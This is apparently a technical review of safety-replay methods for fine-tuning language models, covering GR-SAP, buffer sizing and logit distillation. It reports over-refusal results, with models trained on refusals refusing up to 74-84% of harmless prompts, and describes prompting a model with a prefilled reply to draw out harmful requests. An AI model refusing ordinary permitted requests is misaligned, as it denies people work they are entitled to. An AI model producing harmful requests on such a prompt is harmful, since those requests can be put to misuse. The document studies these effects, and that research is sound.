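If another model's refusals can backfire, a developer might prefer the examples their own model was originally aligned on, but companies seldom release them. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) worked with four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, and only OLMo2 came with its alignment data. They therefore had each model write its own safety examples, and used OLMo2 to check how well such examples replace the real ones.

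### How GR-SAP builds its examples

Chat models learn to answer requests rather than to write them, so Fang and colleagues needed a way to draw harmful requests out of one. They tell the model that it refused a specific request that raised concerns about, say, theft, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. No such request exists. They also write the beginning of the model's reply, "Sure, the specific request is", add an opening quotation mark, and let the model continue from there. The natural continuation is a request that the model might well have refused. They repeat this 512 times for each of 38 topics, from animal abuse to white-collar crime, which yields about 19,500 requests. (Earlier methods of this kind gave no control over the topic, or set it through the system prompt, which some models lack.)

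Each request then goes back to the model as if a new user had sent it, and the model's answer completes the pair. Three filters remove weak requests:

- A small Qwen model measures each request's perplexity, and the filter drops both extremes, about 5% at each end. Very predictable requests tend to be trivial and very unpredictable ones tend to be noise.
- A second filter compares the requests' embeddings and keeps only one of any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.85.
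- A third drops requests whose similarity to their topic's keyword is below 0.5.

In the last step, WildGuard, the classifier that Pham and colleagues also used, flags the unsafe answers, typically less than 10% of the set. Fang and colleagues then show the model each of those requests again, followed by "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it.", and replace the unsafe answer with the resulting refusal. Half of the replay buffer comes from these corrected pairs, if there are enough of them, and half from pairs that were safe to begin with. Generating and cleaning the data took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU, and a developer can reuse the data for other tasks.

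In one of the paper's examples, Llama3 wrote a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues present this as a safety failure, but a novelist could reasonably ask for such a scene. If WildGuard flags answers like this one, the correction step teaches the model to refuse such requests. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an over-refusal test, so we can't tell how often the model refuses reasonable requests.

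Training a model on refusals it wrote itself can make it refuse far more safe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on such refusals, and the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused rose from 2% to 74%. GR-SAP mixes its refusals with nine times as much harmless task data, so the increase is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

### What the mathematics does and doesn't guarantee

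Fang and colleagues support the method with a formula for how far the model-written data can stray from the original. Suppose the original alignment data C consists of requests x drawn from a distribution D, with answers drawn from μ(·|x). The model-written data Ĉ has requests drawn from D̂, and answers drawn from the aligned model's own distribution P(·|x). Then

KL(C ‖ Ĉ) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ(·|x) ‖ P(·|x))],

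where E is the average over the original requests. The first term, the query shift, measures how much the two sets of requests differ. The second measures how much the model's answers to the original requests differ from the original answers.

This standard identity holds for any two datasets built this way, so the mismatch has only these two sources. Experiments are needed to tell whether either source is small.

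The evidence on the requests is mixed. Fang and colleagues compared datasets with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The requests that OLMo2 wrote scored 0.455 against its original alignment requests, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293. The model's requests are clearly closer, but 0.455 seems too low to justify the paper's description of the shift as "minimal". The model's answers were closer to the originals than its requests were, scoring 0.646 compared with 0.244 for the public datasets.

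The second term should be negligible for a capable model, the argument goes, because alignment training minimises exactly this quantity. That is plausible when the model was aligned by copying example answers, as the OLMo2 version tested here was. It is less clear for models also trained on rewards or preferences, where there may be no single set of answers to match. The formula also describes the data before correction, whereas the corrected refusals, which account for most of the benefit, deliberately differ from what the model would have said.

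A second theorem bounds the loss of safety after fine-tuning. The bound shrinks as the two mismatches shrink and as the replay share grows. But it contains unspecified constants, so a developer can't use it to predict how much safety to expect. And in the paper's tests, larger replay shares eventually raised harm again.

### Original, public and model-written data compared

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical questions. The replay share was 10%, or roughly 720 to 1,020 safety examples depending on the task. The safety examples replaced task examples, so the total stayed the same. The harmful score is the share of answers that WildGuard labels unsafe, averaged over four sets of test requests. The table shows the average of this score over the five tasks, with three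 runs of each.

| Safety examples | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None (task-only) | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | not released | not released | not released |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

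With GR-SAP, all four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. Llama3's score, where lower is safer, was 3.73% before fine-tuning, 6.28% after task-only fine-tuning, and 0.58% with GR-SAP. So the method adds refusals as well as preserving them, which is welcome but different from the preservation it is named for.

On OLMo2, the model-written examples did as well as the original ones, scoring 0.50% against 0.60%, even though the original data had an advantage. Part of it came from the training portions of two collections whose test portions supplied some of the harmful requests. However, fine-tuning on the task alone did little harm to OLMo2's safety, raising its score by only 0.35 points, so almost any decent set of refusals might have closed the gap. A comparison on Llama3 would be more interesting because it had more safety to preserve, but its original data isn't available.

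Adding BeaverTails examples made three of the four models far less safe than adding nothing, and made little difference to the fourth, Mistral. Fang and colleagues did not train on the unsafe answers that BeaverTails also contains, which might otherwise explain the result. According to the appendix, they removed every pair labelled unsafe, and every pair with an empty answer, from both BeaverTails and Aegis.

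But an answer labeled "safe" isn't always a refusal, and a model trained on answers that engage with risky requests can learn to do the same. This is probably also why random BeaverTails examples made Llama less safe in the DataRx experiments.

The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to public data. Fang and colleagues used WildGuard to check the model-written answers and corrected the ones it flagged, but they describe no such check for BeaverTails. A version of BeaverTails repaired with new refusals, like the one Pham and colleagues made, would have been a fairer comparison.

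Aegis is a fairer test of public data. It performs about as well as GR-SAP on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but GR-SAP is clearly better on Llama3 and OLMo2. On OLMo2, replaying Aegis raised harm from 0.95% to 2.53%, perhaps because its answers were less cautious than those of OLMo2 itself, which already refused almost every harmful request.

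GR-SAP uses WildGuard both to select which answers to correct and to grade the final models, so the method may be partly fitted to its judge. To justify the choice, Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama Guard on the four starting models. The two judges ranked the models in the same order but gave different unsafe rates for Mistral (37.25% against 23.60%). Scoring the fine-tuned models with a second judge would have been a stronger check. The direction of the results is probably right, even if the sizes aren't, because plain refusals are easy to recognise.

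The method changed task accuracy by less than one point in most cases on OLMo2, Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Mistral's accuracy fell more, from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on the pronoun task. The pronoun scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.5 points) that one bad run may account for most of the drop, but the risk of a bad run still matters to developers.

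### Whether the model's own wording explains the gain

Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons for GR-SAP's slight lead over the original data on OLMo2. One is the corrected answers. The other is that the model wrote the examples itself, so that training on them disturbs it less. They also built the Llama3 data in stages, which helps to separate the two:

| Replay data written by Llama3 | Harmful score |
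|---|---|
| None (task-only) | 6.28% |
| Unfiltered, uncorrected pairs | 5.91% |
| After all three request filters | 5.99% |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers dropped | 4.99% |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers corrected | 0.58% |

Llama3 wrote the answers at every stage, and its uncorrected answers barely helped. The request filters made no consistent difference either. Most of the improvement came from correcting unsafe answers instead of dropping them. This agrees with the DataRx finding that a model gains most from refusals it doesn't yet give. On OLMo2, which rarely answered unsafely, the whole cleaning process lowered the score only from 0.55% to 0.50%.

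These runs don't show that the model's own wording is useless, because the corrected refusals are also in its own words. Testing that would require keeping the content of the refusals fixed and changing only the writer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, though with a different kind of model and a different aim. They used s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its refusals were weak, and the researchers wanted to make it safer without making it worse at reasoning.

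They trained s1.1-7B on a public set of refusals in two separate runs, once with the published wording and once after the model had reworded each refusal and the reasoning before it. Safe answers to harmful requests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the published wording and to 96.3% with the model's own. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the published wording and to 48.7% with the model's own. With a second dataset, both wordings gave 98.4% safe answers, but reasoning accuracy was 21.1% with the published wording and 42.3% with the model's own. The model's own wording therefore preserved more of its reasoning ability but did not measurably improve its safety.

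(One result seems to say otherwise. When Xie and colleagues used a form of LoRA instead of training the full model, the published wording produced no safety gain at all, while the reworded data raised safety to 98.7%. But in the run with the published wording, the scores on all three sets behind the safety average match the untrained model's to the decimal, as do two of the reasoning scores. That looks more like a run in which the model hardly learned anything.)

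Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ThinkSafe*. They also repaired reasoning models with weakened refusals, without training them on a new task. They put an instruction before each harmful request saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse, then trained the model on the answers that Llama Guard accepted. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the combined safety score from 19.6% to 4.5%. The score is an average of three harmfulness rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

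Lee and colleagues also tried the method without the instruction. They sampled five ordinary answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. This scored 21.3%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Much of the reason is that the filter removes nearly every request the model finds difficult. If a model answers a request safely half the time, all five answers will be safe about 3% of the time. The remaining data is mostly refusals that the model already gives reliably.

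Even when instructed to refuse, a model fails to give a usable refusal to some requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B one attempt at each of about 40,000 harmful political requests, 19.88% of the attempts didn't produce a refusal that WildGuard accepted. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions cut this to 0.20%. Discarding the failed requests would remove many of the examples most needed for training.

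An experiment by Lee and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's own refusals make it safest. They had two reasoning models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write refusals for each other. The DeepSeek model's safety score rose 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with about 8 points with its own. But both models became less accurate at reasoning after training on the other's data, with Qwen losing 22.6 points.

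These results suggest that a refusal's content matters most for safety, and that having the model write the refusal mainly preserves its other abilities. Fang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task they were training, so GR-SAP couldn't have detected the second benefit. Gemma-2-2B may be an exception. It became less safe even after training on o1-mini's plain refusals, and nobody has checked whether refusals in its own words would have prevented that.

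### Replay without prompts

Fang and colleagues steer the model towards harmful topics, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use no steering in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and have it generate text from only the start-of-text token. During fine-tuning, they multiply the loss on these samples by a coefficient that sets the strength of the replay, and add the result to the task loss.

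The method has a neat justification. Let p be the frozen original model and q the model in training, and let x be a text that the original model wrote. The KL divergence between the two is

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(x)] − E[log q(x)],

where both averages are over texts drawn from p. The first term doesn't involve q, so it stays constant throughout training. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the sampled texts, since log q(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of their tokens. So ordinary next-token training on the original model's samples is, on average, the same as penalising the new model for diverging from the original. The two losses differ by a constant and have the same expected gradient. Any particular batch is noisier, because a sample shows only the token that the original model happened to pick and not the probabilities of the alternatives.

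This penalty holds the model to its old behaviour, including its failures to refuse. Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. Among many samples, about one in ten will be compliant. If q is the new model's probability of refusing, the average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9, the original model's refusal rate.

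The same reasoning helps explain the Llama3 results. At the start of fine-tuning, q equals p, the divergence is zero, and replaying the model's own samples does not change the model on average. Replay starts to reverse changes only after the task data have caused them. We could therefore expect uncorrected answers, at best, to return Llama3 to its starting 3.73%. This reasoning is only approximate here, because Fang and colleagues sampled in a way that favours likelier tokens. A corrected refusal is a text that the original model was unlikely to write, so training on it changes the model from the first step.

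However, uncorrected replay left Llama3 at 5.91%, well above 3.73%. This may be because the penalty applies only to the kinds of text that were sampled. Most of Llama3's unsafe answers before fine-tuning were to WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, whereas the requests generated with GR-SAP's prompt seem mostly direct.

Coverage is an even bigger concern for replay without prompts. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start token, it wrote the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. These resemble the web pages and documents used in pretraining, even though the model had since been trained as a chat assistant. Marek and colleagues chose to omit prompts for two reasons. Developers typically train chat models only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so the models may not write realistic user requests. A hand-made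 list of prompts might also miss much of what a model knows.

The method preserved general knowledge well. Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on three knowledge tests, but a KL penalty on self-written text almost eliminated the drop. A KL penalty on public pretraining data from another model family worked equally well. But next-token training on that public data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model was learning an unfamiliar kind of text.

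Marek and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and I'd be surprised if this form of replay protected them well, because essays about Cinderella contain few examples of an assistant refusing a user. Most of their other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. Those experiments revealed a limit that replay can't remove. A small model trained on a great deal of text had no spare capacity, and could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English.

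### Reconstructing the instructions

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that a chat model can write plausible user requests, at least if it is large. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote an instruction. They repeated this 100,000 times to approximate the instructions Meta had used for alignment. Many of the generated instructions covered coding, mathematics and reasoning, which public collections tend to under-represent.

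Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every instruction. All three models then scored all nine answers, and the one with the highest average score went into the dataset. Ding and Wang mixed these instruction-answer pairs with private medical data. The replay share was 83%, compared with 10% in GR-SAP.

Llama averaged 39.00 on four general benchmarks before fine-tuning and 39.21 afterwards. When each of eight public datasets replaced the reconstructed one, the averages ranged from 35.91 to 38.81. Replacing the committee with a single unfiltered answer from Llama gave an average of 38.81, and using the best of three Llama answers gave 39.06. A developer could therefore skip the committee and lose almost nothing, although the single-answer version only matched the best public dataset. Chance could account for some of these small differences, and without a task-only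 run, the comparison doesn't show how much forgetting there was to prevent. Ding and Wang didn't test safety either.

The effect of self-written replay depends on which tasks it covers. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested this in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* by having a frozen Qwen3-4B write questions and answers from task descriptions. Without replay, training on a Chinese task that involves judging a writer's stance lowered average accuracy by 4.34 points on tasks that were not used in the replay. Replay for a single task only reduced the loss to 3.99 points, but with replay for four different tasks, accuracy rose by 1.07 points, about the same as with real examples.

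These are tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they support spreading safety requests over many topics, as Fang and colleagues did with their 38. Cho and colleagues also found that averages can hide forgetting. In one run, 3.56% of the model's answers on held-out tasks went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy looked unchanged. An attack success rate could hide forgetting in the same way if new refusals on some topics offset lost ones on others. Comparing answers to the same requests before and after fine-tuning would reveal the lost refusals.

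## How many safety examples are enough

Replay methods differ widely in how much safety data they use. Fang and colleagues replayed one safety example for every nine task examples, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used one for every hundred. Too few safety examples leave refusals unprotected, and too many can make the model refuse harmless requests. In some experiments, using more safety examples even made the model comply with more harmful requests.

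### Experiments that varied the amount

To teach base models to refuse, Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture. Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mixture), and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) were enough to reduce it greatly. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

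The model wrongly refused more harmless prompts as the number of safety examples grew. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 such prompts from an early version of XSTest, including one that asks where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of them. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. They didn't try more than 2,000 examples, and they don't know whether larger models need more.

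*Unforgotten Safety* (2025), by Alssum, Itani and colleagues, found that a much smaller buffer was enough. The researchers aligned Llama 2 7B themselves, using 10,000 examples from the public WildJailbreak dataset. They then trained it on 5,000 examples, of which 90% were arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 10% were harmful requests with harmful answers. Without any defence, the ASR reached 76.7%. Replaying 50, 150 or 250 safety examples with logit distillation, which trains the model to match the scores the aligned model gave to every possible next token, lowered the ASR to 3.5%, 2.4% and 2.3% respectively.

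Replaying 50 safety examples offset most of the damage from 500 harmful ones. Another 200 gained only about one point, which may be due to chance. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 20.4% and 21.8%, compared with 22.4% without replay. Alssum and colleagues reported over-refusal only for the 250-example buffer, so it is unclear whether 50 examples would have caused fewer unwanted refusals. With 250, the model refused an average of 14.4% of harmless prompts across three sets, compared with 1.3% without replay.

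Fang and colleagues varied the replay share from 0 to 30% and found that harm was usually lowest near 10%. Above 10%, harm rose most clearly for Llama3 on WildJailbreak's test prompts. After training on GSM8K, the model gave harmful answers to 0.86% of these prompts with a 10% share and 8.07% with a 30% share. After training on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the figures were 0.62% and 4.54%.

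Even with these increases, a 30% share was still far better than no replay. Llama3's rate of harmful answers to the same prompts rose from 10.5% before training to 22.9% after fine-tuning on GSM8K alone. Too much replay therefore gave up part of the safety gain without making the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal at any share.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of safety examples for three aligned models trained on GSM8K. The effect of adding more examples depended on their source. With random examples from BeaverTails, a larger share made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small number of examples lowered ASR considerably, but in some cases adding more raised it again. At a 1% share, or about 72 examples, Aegis cut Llama's ASR from 31.0% to 5.4%, whereas BeaverTails raised it to 67.7%. Settings with lower ASR generally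 had more over-refusal on XSTest, so the share with the lowest ASR was not necessarily the best.

### Converting counts into shares, weights and tokens

The same number of safety examples can have a strong or weak effect depending on how training combines them with the task data. With n safety examples and m task examples, the replay share is r = n/(n + m). For example, 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples make up 500/5,500, or 9.1%, of the training data. If training gives every example equal weight, the average loss is

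(1 − r) × task loss + r × safety loss.

If safety examples make up a share r of the training mix, the average loss is (1 − r) times the task loss plus r times the safety loss. Dividing this by 1 − r gives the task loss a weight of 1 and the safety loss a weight of r/(1 − r), which is 0.1 for a 9.1% share.

However, training code often averages the loss over tokens instead of examples, so long answers count for more than short ones. Suppose each refusal has 60 tokens and each task answer has 200. If refusals make up 10% of the examples, every 100 examples contain 600 refusal tokens and 18,000 task tokens, so replay supplies 3.2% of the tokens the model trains on. If the task answers were single letters, at about two tokens each including the end marker, replay would supply 77%. The table applies the same assumptions to a training set of 7,168 examples, the size that Fang and colleagues used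 for GSM8K.

| Replay share | Safety examples | Weight relative to the task | Share of tokens, 200-token answers | Share of tokens, two-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 5% | 358 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 10% | 717 | 0.11 | 3.2% | 77% |
| 30% | 2,150 | 0.43 | 11.4% | 93% |

A share that works for multiple-choice questions may therefore be much too small for translation. The results of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues for Llama3, all at a 1% share, mostly fit this account:

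| Task | Usual answer | ASR, task-only | ASR with Aegis | ASR with BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun questions | A choice between two options | 16.5% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K arithmetic | A short worked solution | 31.0% | 5.4% | 67.7% |
| Python and other code | A program | 28.5% | 21.8% | 65.9% |
| Translation | One or more paragraphs | 14.0% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

On the pronoun task, Aegis helped a lot and BeaverTails did a lot of harm. Neither made much difference on translation, as we'd expect if long task answers outweighed the safety examples. The code results fit that explanation less well, because BeaverTails did great damage there even though Aegis helped only a little. For Qwen2.5, though, Aegis worked well on code, lowering the ASR from 20.7% to 3.2%. The tasks differ in more than answer length, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the number of safety tokens held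 constant.

Some training code calculates the task loss and the safety loss separately, then adds them using a coefficient that the developer chooses. If a batch of 16 examples includes one safety example and every example has equal weight, the safety example gets 1/16 of the total weight in the loss. The safety example gets half if the code averages the task and safety losses separately and uses a coefficient of 1.

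Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the losses separately, so their 9.1% share understates how strongly they trained on safety data. When they trained Mistral to reproduce the stored answers, 500 examples lowered its ASR to 1.0%. But it then refused 66.4% of the harmless OR-Bench-hard prompts, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning. A smaller coefficient might have given a better balance with the same 500 examples. They didn't test other buffer sizes, so their results don't show whether a smaller buffer would have done as well.

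The number of passes through the data matters too. Bianchi and colleagues trained for four passes, so training could use each safety example up to four times. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained for only one pass.

### Why the results disagree

These conversions help explain why Alssum and colleagues found so little difference between 50 and 250 examples. Their loss gives replay its own coefficient, so a larger buffer makes the safety examples more varied without increasing their total weight. They trained for three passes in batches of five, or about 3,000 updates. If each update included at least one safety example, the model would see each example at least about 60 times with a buffer of 50 and 12 times with a buffer of 250. In the other three experiments, a larger buffer increased both variety and weight.

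Their result suggests that replay needs surprisingly little variety. But the model had an advantage because the replay buffer came from the same data the researchers had used to align it. A developer who takes refusal examples from another source may need a wider selection.

Another difference is that Fang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so raising the share from 10% to 30% removed about 1,400 of GSM8K's 6,451 task examples. This probably doesn't explain why harm rose, since less task data would normally cause less forgetting. Bach and colleagues, for example, found that training on a random part of the task data lowered ASR. Replacing task examples could still hurt performance on the new task, so a developer who can train for slightly longer should add safety examples without removing task examples.

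Fang and colleagues suggest that a large volume of generated data adds noise and blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Another possible explanation is that they ran short of corrected refusals, the most useful examples. Under their procedure, these refusals were meant to fill half the buffer, but they made up only a small part of the generated data.

Suppose a model had 400 corrected refusals available. Filling half the buffer would take 358 of them at a 10% share, but 1,075 at a 30% share, where the 400 available would fill less than a fifth. The rest of the buffer would be answers the model already gives, which tend to keep it near its original behaviour. That would fit the Llama3 result, where the harm rate at a 30% share was 8.07%, not far below the starting 10.5%. Testing this explanation would require increasing the share while keeping the proportion of corrected refusals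 constant.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the examples selected from Aegis cover too narrow a range of risks, so the model overfits to them as their share grows. With BeaverTails, a larger share adds more of the "safe" answers that aren't refusals.

The amount of replay needed also depends on the starting model. A base model has to learn from the safety examples which requests to refuse, whereas an aligned model already refuses many of them. This may be why Pham and colleagues' model, apparently a base version, kept getting much safer as the number of random refusals rose from 100 to 1,000. Aligned models also differ from one another. With the same 1% share of Aegis data, Mistral remained far less safe than Llama.

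Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate usually reduces a model's safety more, so a replay buffer that is large enough at a lower rate may be too small at a higher one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 for fine-tuning on task data alone. The higher rate reduced safety much more on most tasks, but it also generally produced better task scores, so developers have a reason to choose it.

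Better examples can also make up for a smaller buffer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied their selection method to data built with GR-SAP. Without replaying more data, they reduced Llama's average ASR from 12.0% with randomly chosen examples to 3.4% by selecting the examples that increased refusal the most.

### Refusals and ordinary data

Over-refusal depends on how much general data the model sees as well as on the number of refusal examples. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) taught a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. In an early version, they increased the number of refusal examples to 1,539 but included only 200 general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the training mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

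They then kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers fixed while varying the amount of general data. As the share of general data rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. It rose to 11.8% at 60%, but the test had only 34 harmless prompts, so that increase was just two more refusals. Safety fell from 100% to 87.5% as the general share reached 50%, but that was only two failures among 16 harmful requests.

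The broad effect of general data is believable, but the exact best share is not, and Menezes and colleagues call for a larger test. Their experiment is also closer to Bianchi's than to ordinary replay, because the model had little safe behavior to preserve. The results are still a reason not to copy a buffer size from a paper that used much more task data.

Training on refusals alone is the extreme case of this imbalance. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training cut an eight-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%.

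The wording of the safety answers also affects how often a model wrongly refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both, using 256 to 2,048 safety examples. Training on reasons alone led to fewer wrongful refusals at every size, so a developer whose model refuses too often could try that instead of shrinking the buffer.

### Finding the smallest sufficient amount

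No published number is safe to copy, but a share of about 1% is a sensible place to start if the model is already aligned and the refusals are clean. A developer can then search upwards:

1. Measure the ASR, over-refusal and task score of the starting model, and of the model after task-only fine-tuning. Set limits for all three before trying replay. For example, ASR might have to stay within two points of the starting model's, over-refusal within five, and the task score within one point of the task-only result.
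2. Check a sample of the safety examples by hand, then train with a 1% share. If ASR ends up higher than after task-only fine-tuning, repair or replace the examples before adding more.
3. Keep all the task data and double the buffer each time. With 5,000 task examples, this means trying 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 safety examples. Each larger buffer should contain the previous one, with the same mix of topics and the same proportion of harmless prompts.
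4. Choose the smallest buffer that meets all three limits. Repeat that run and the next smaller one with at least three random seeds, drawing new safety examples each time.
5. Test the chosen model on prompts that played no part in the choice.

The learning rate, the number of passes and the way the code averages losses should stay the same throughout. If the code has a replay coefficient, the developer should tune it in separate runs with the buffer fixed. Recording how many safety tokens the model trains on is also useful, because a later task with longer answers may need more examples to get the same effect.

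Menezes and colleagues recommend 150 to 300 test prompts for each kind of behaviour. They also recommend the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for a percentage and works well even near zero. If a model complies with none of 16 harmful requests, the 95% interval shows that its true ASR could still be as high as 19%. If it complies with none of 240, the upper limit is 1.6%. The test prompts should include some disguised requests and some in the format of the task.

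Both models should answer the same prompts, because this makes small differences easier to detect. McNemar's test, which Menezes and colleagues also recommend, uses only the prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose the model trained with 100 safety examples complies with 12 harmful requests that the model trained with 200 refuses, and refuses three that the other model complies with. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the larger buffer probably helped. The test compares only two training runs, so the repeats with different seeds are still necessary.

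If no buffer size meets all three limits, doubling the buffer again is unlikely to help. The developer would do better to change which examples are in the buffer, or the loss used to train on them.

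## Training on stored answers or on the original model's probabilities

A developer can train on a replay example, which is a request with a stored answer, in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to reproduce the stored answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Logit distillation uses the same text but trains the model to match the probabilities that the original aligned model gave each possible next token. In one experiment with the same 500 examples, Mistral complied with 1% of harmful requests after supervised replay and 47% after distillation, but supervised replay also made it refuse far more harmless requests.

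### The combined loss

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado put both kinds of replay into one loss:

L = CE(task answers) + β × CE(stored safe answers) + α × MSE(current logits, stored logits),

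where CE is cross-entropy and MSE is mean squared error. The first term teaches the task. The second raises the probability of every token in the stored safe answers. For the third, the developer runs the aligned model once over each stored request and answer before fine-tuning and saves its logits at every position in the answer. Training then penalises the squared difference between those logits and the current model's.

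The two coefficients define the named variants. Experience replay (ER) uses only supervised replay (β = 1, α = 0), and dark experience replay (DER) uses only distillation (β = 0, α = 1). DER++ sets both coefficients to 1, and task-only fine-tuning sets both to 0.

DER and DER++ come from work on image classifiers by Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. "Dark" refers to the information in the probabilities that a trained network gives to wrong answers, which is missing from a label that gives only the correct answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to call it a garbage truck, but still much more likely to call it that than a carrot.

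The original DER saved the network's logits while it was still learning, so some of them could be badly biased towards recent tasks. Buzzega and colleagues added the correct labels in DER++ to counter this. In safety replay, the logits come from the finished aligned model, and the extra loss term for the labels can instead correct responses to requests that the aligned model handles badly.

Buzzega and colleagues matched logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. Changing the logit of a token with a one-in-a-million probability hardly affects the KL divergence, but it adds as much to the squared error as the same change in the most likely token's logit. Hinton and colleagues point out that very low logits may be mostly noise, since ordinary training barely constrains them, but may also hold useful knowledge, so matching them could hurt or help. Kim, Oh and colleagues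 (2021) found that squared error worked better than KL divergence in their distillation experiments, reported in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*.

Values of α aren't interchangeable between papers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the squared error over the whole vocabulary, while the formula in *Unforgotten Safety*, by Alssum and colleagues, sums it. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same α would make the summed term 32,000 times as strong as the averaged one. Saving the logits for 500 answers of 200 tokens each, at two bytes per number, would take about 6.4 gigabytes for Mistral and about 26 for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

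### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and the model is about to start its answer to a harmful request. The aligned model gave these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Fine-tuning has changed them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The stored answer starts with "Sorry".

Cross-entropy pushes each logit by the token's target probability minus its current probability. The target is 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for the other tokens, so the push on "Sorry" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Squared error, averaged over the three tokens, pushes each logit by two thirds of the gap between the stored logit and the current one. If each logit is the natural logarithm of its token's probability, the push on "Sorry" is ⅔ × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.2) ≈ 0.61.

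| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model's probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability after some fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Push from the stored answer | +0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Push from the stored logits | +0.61 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Push from the stored answer, once the model is back at its aligned probabilities | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Push from the stored logits at that point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

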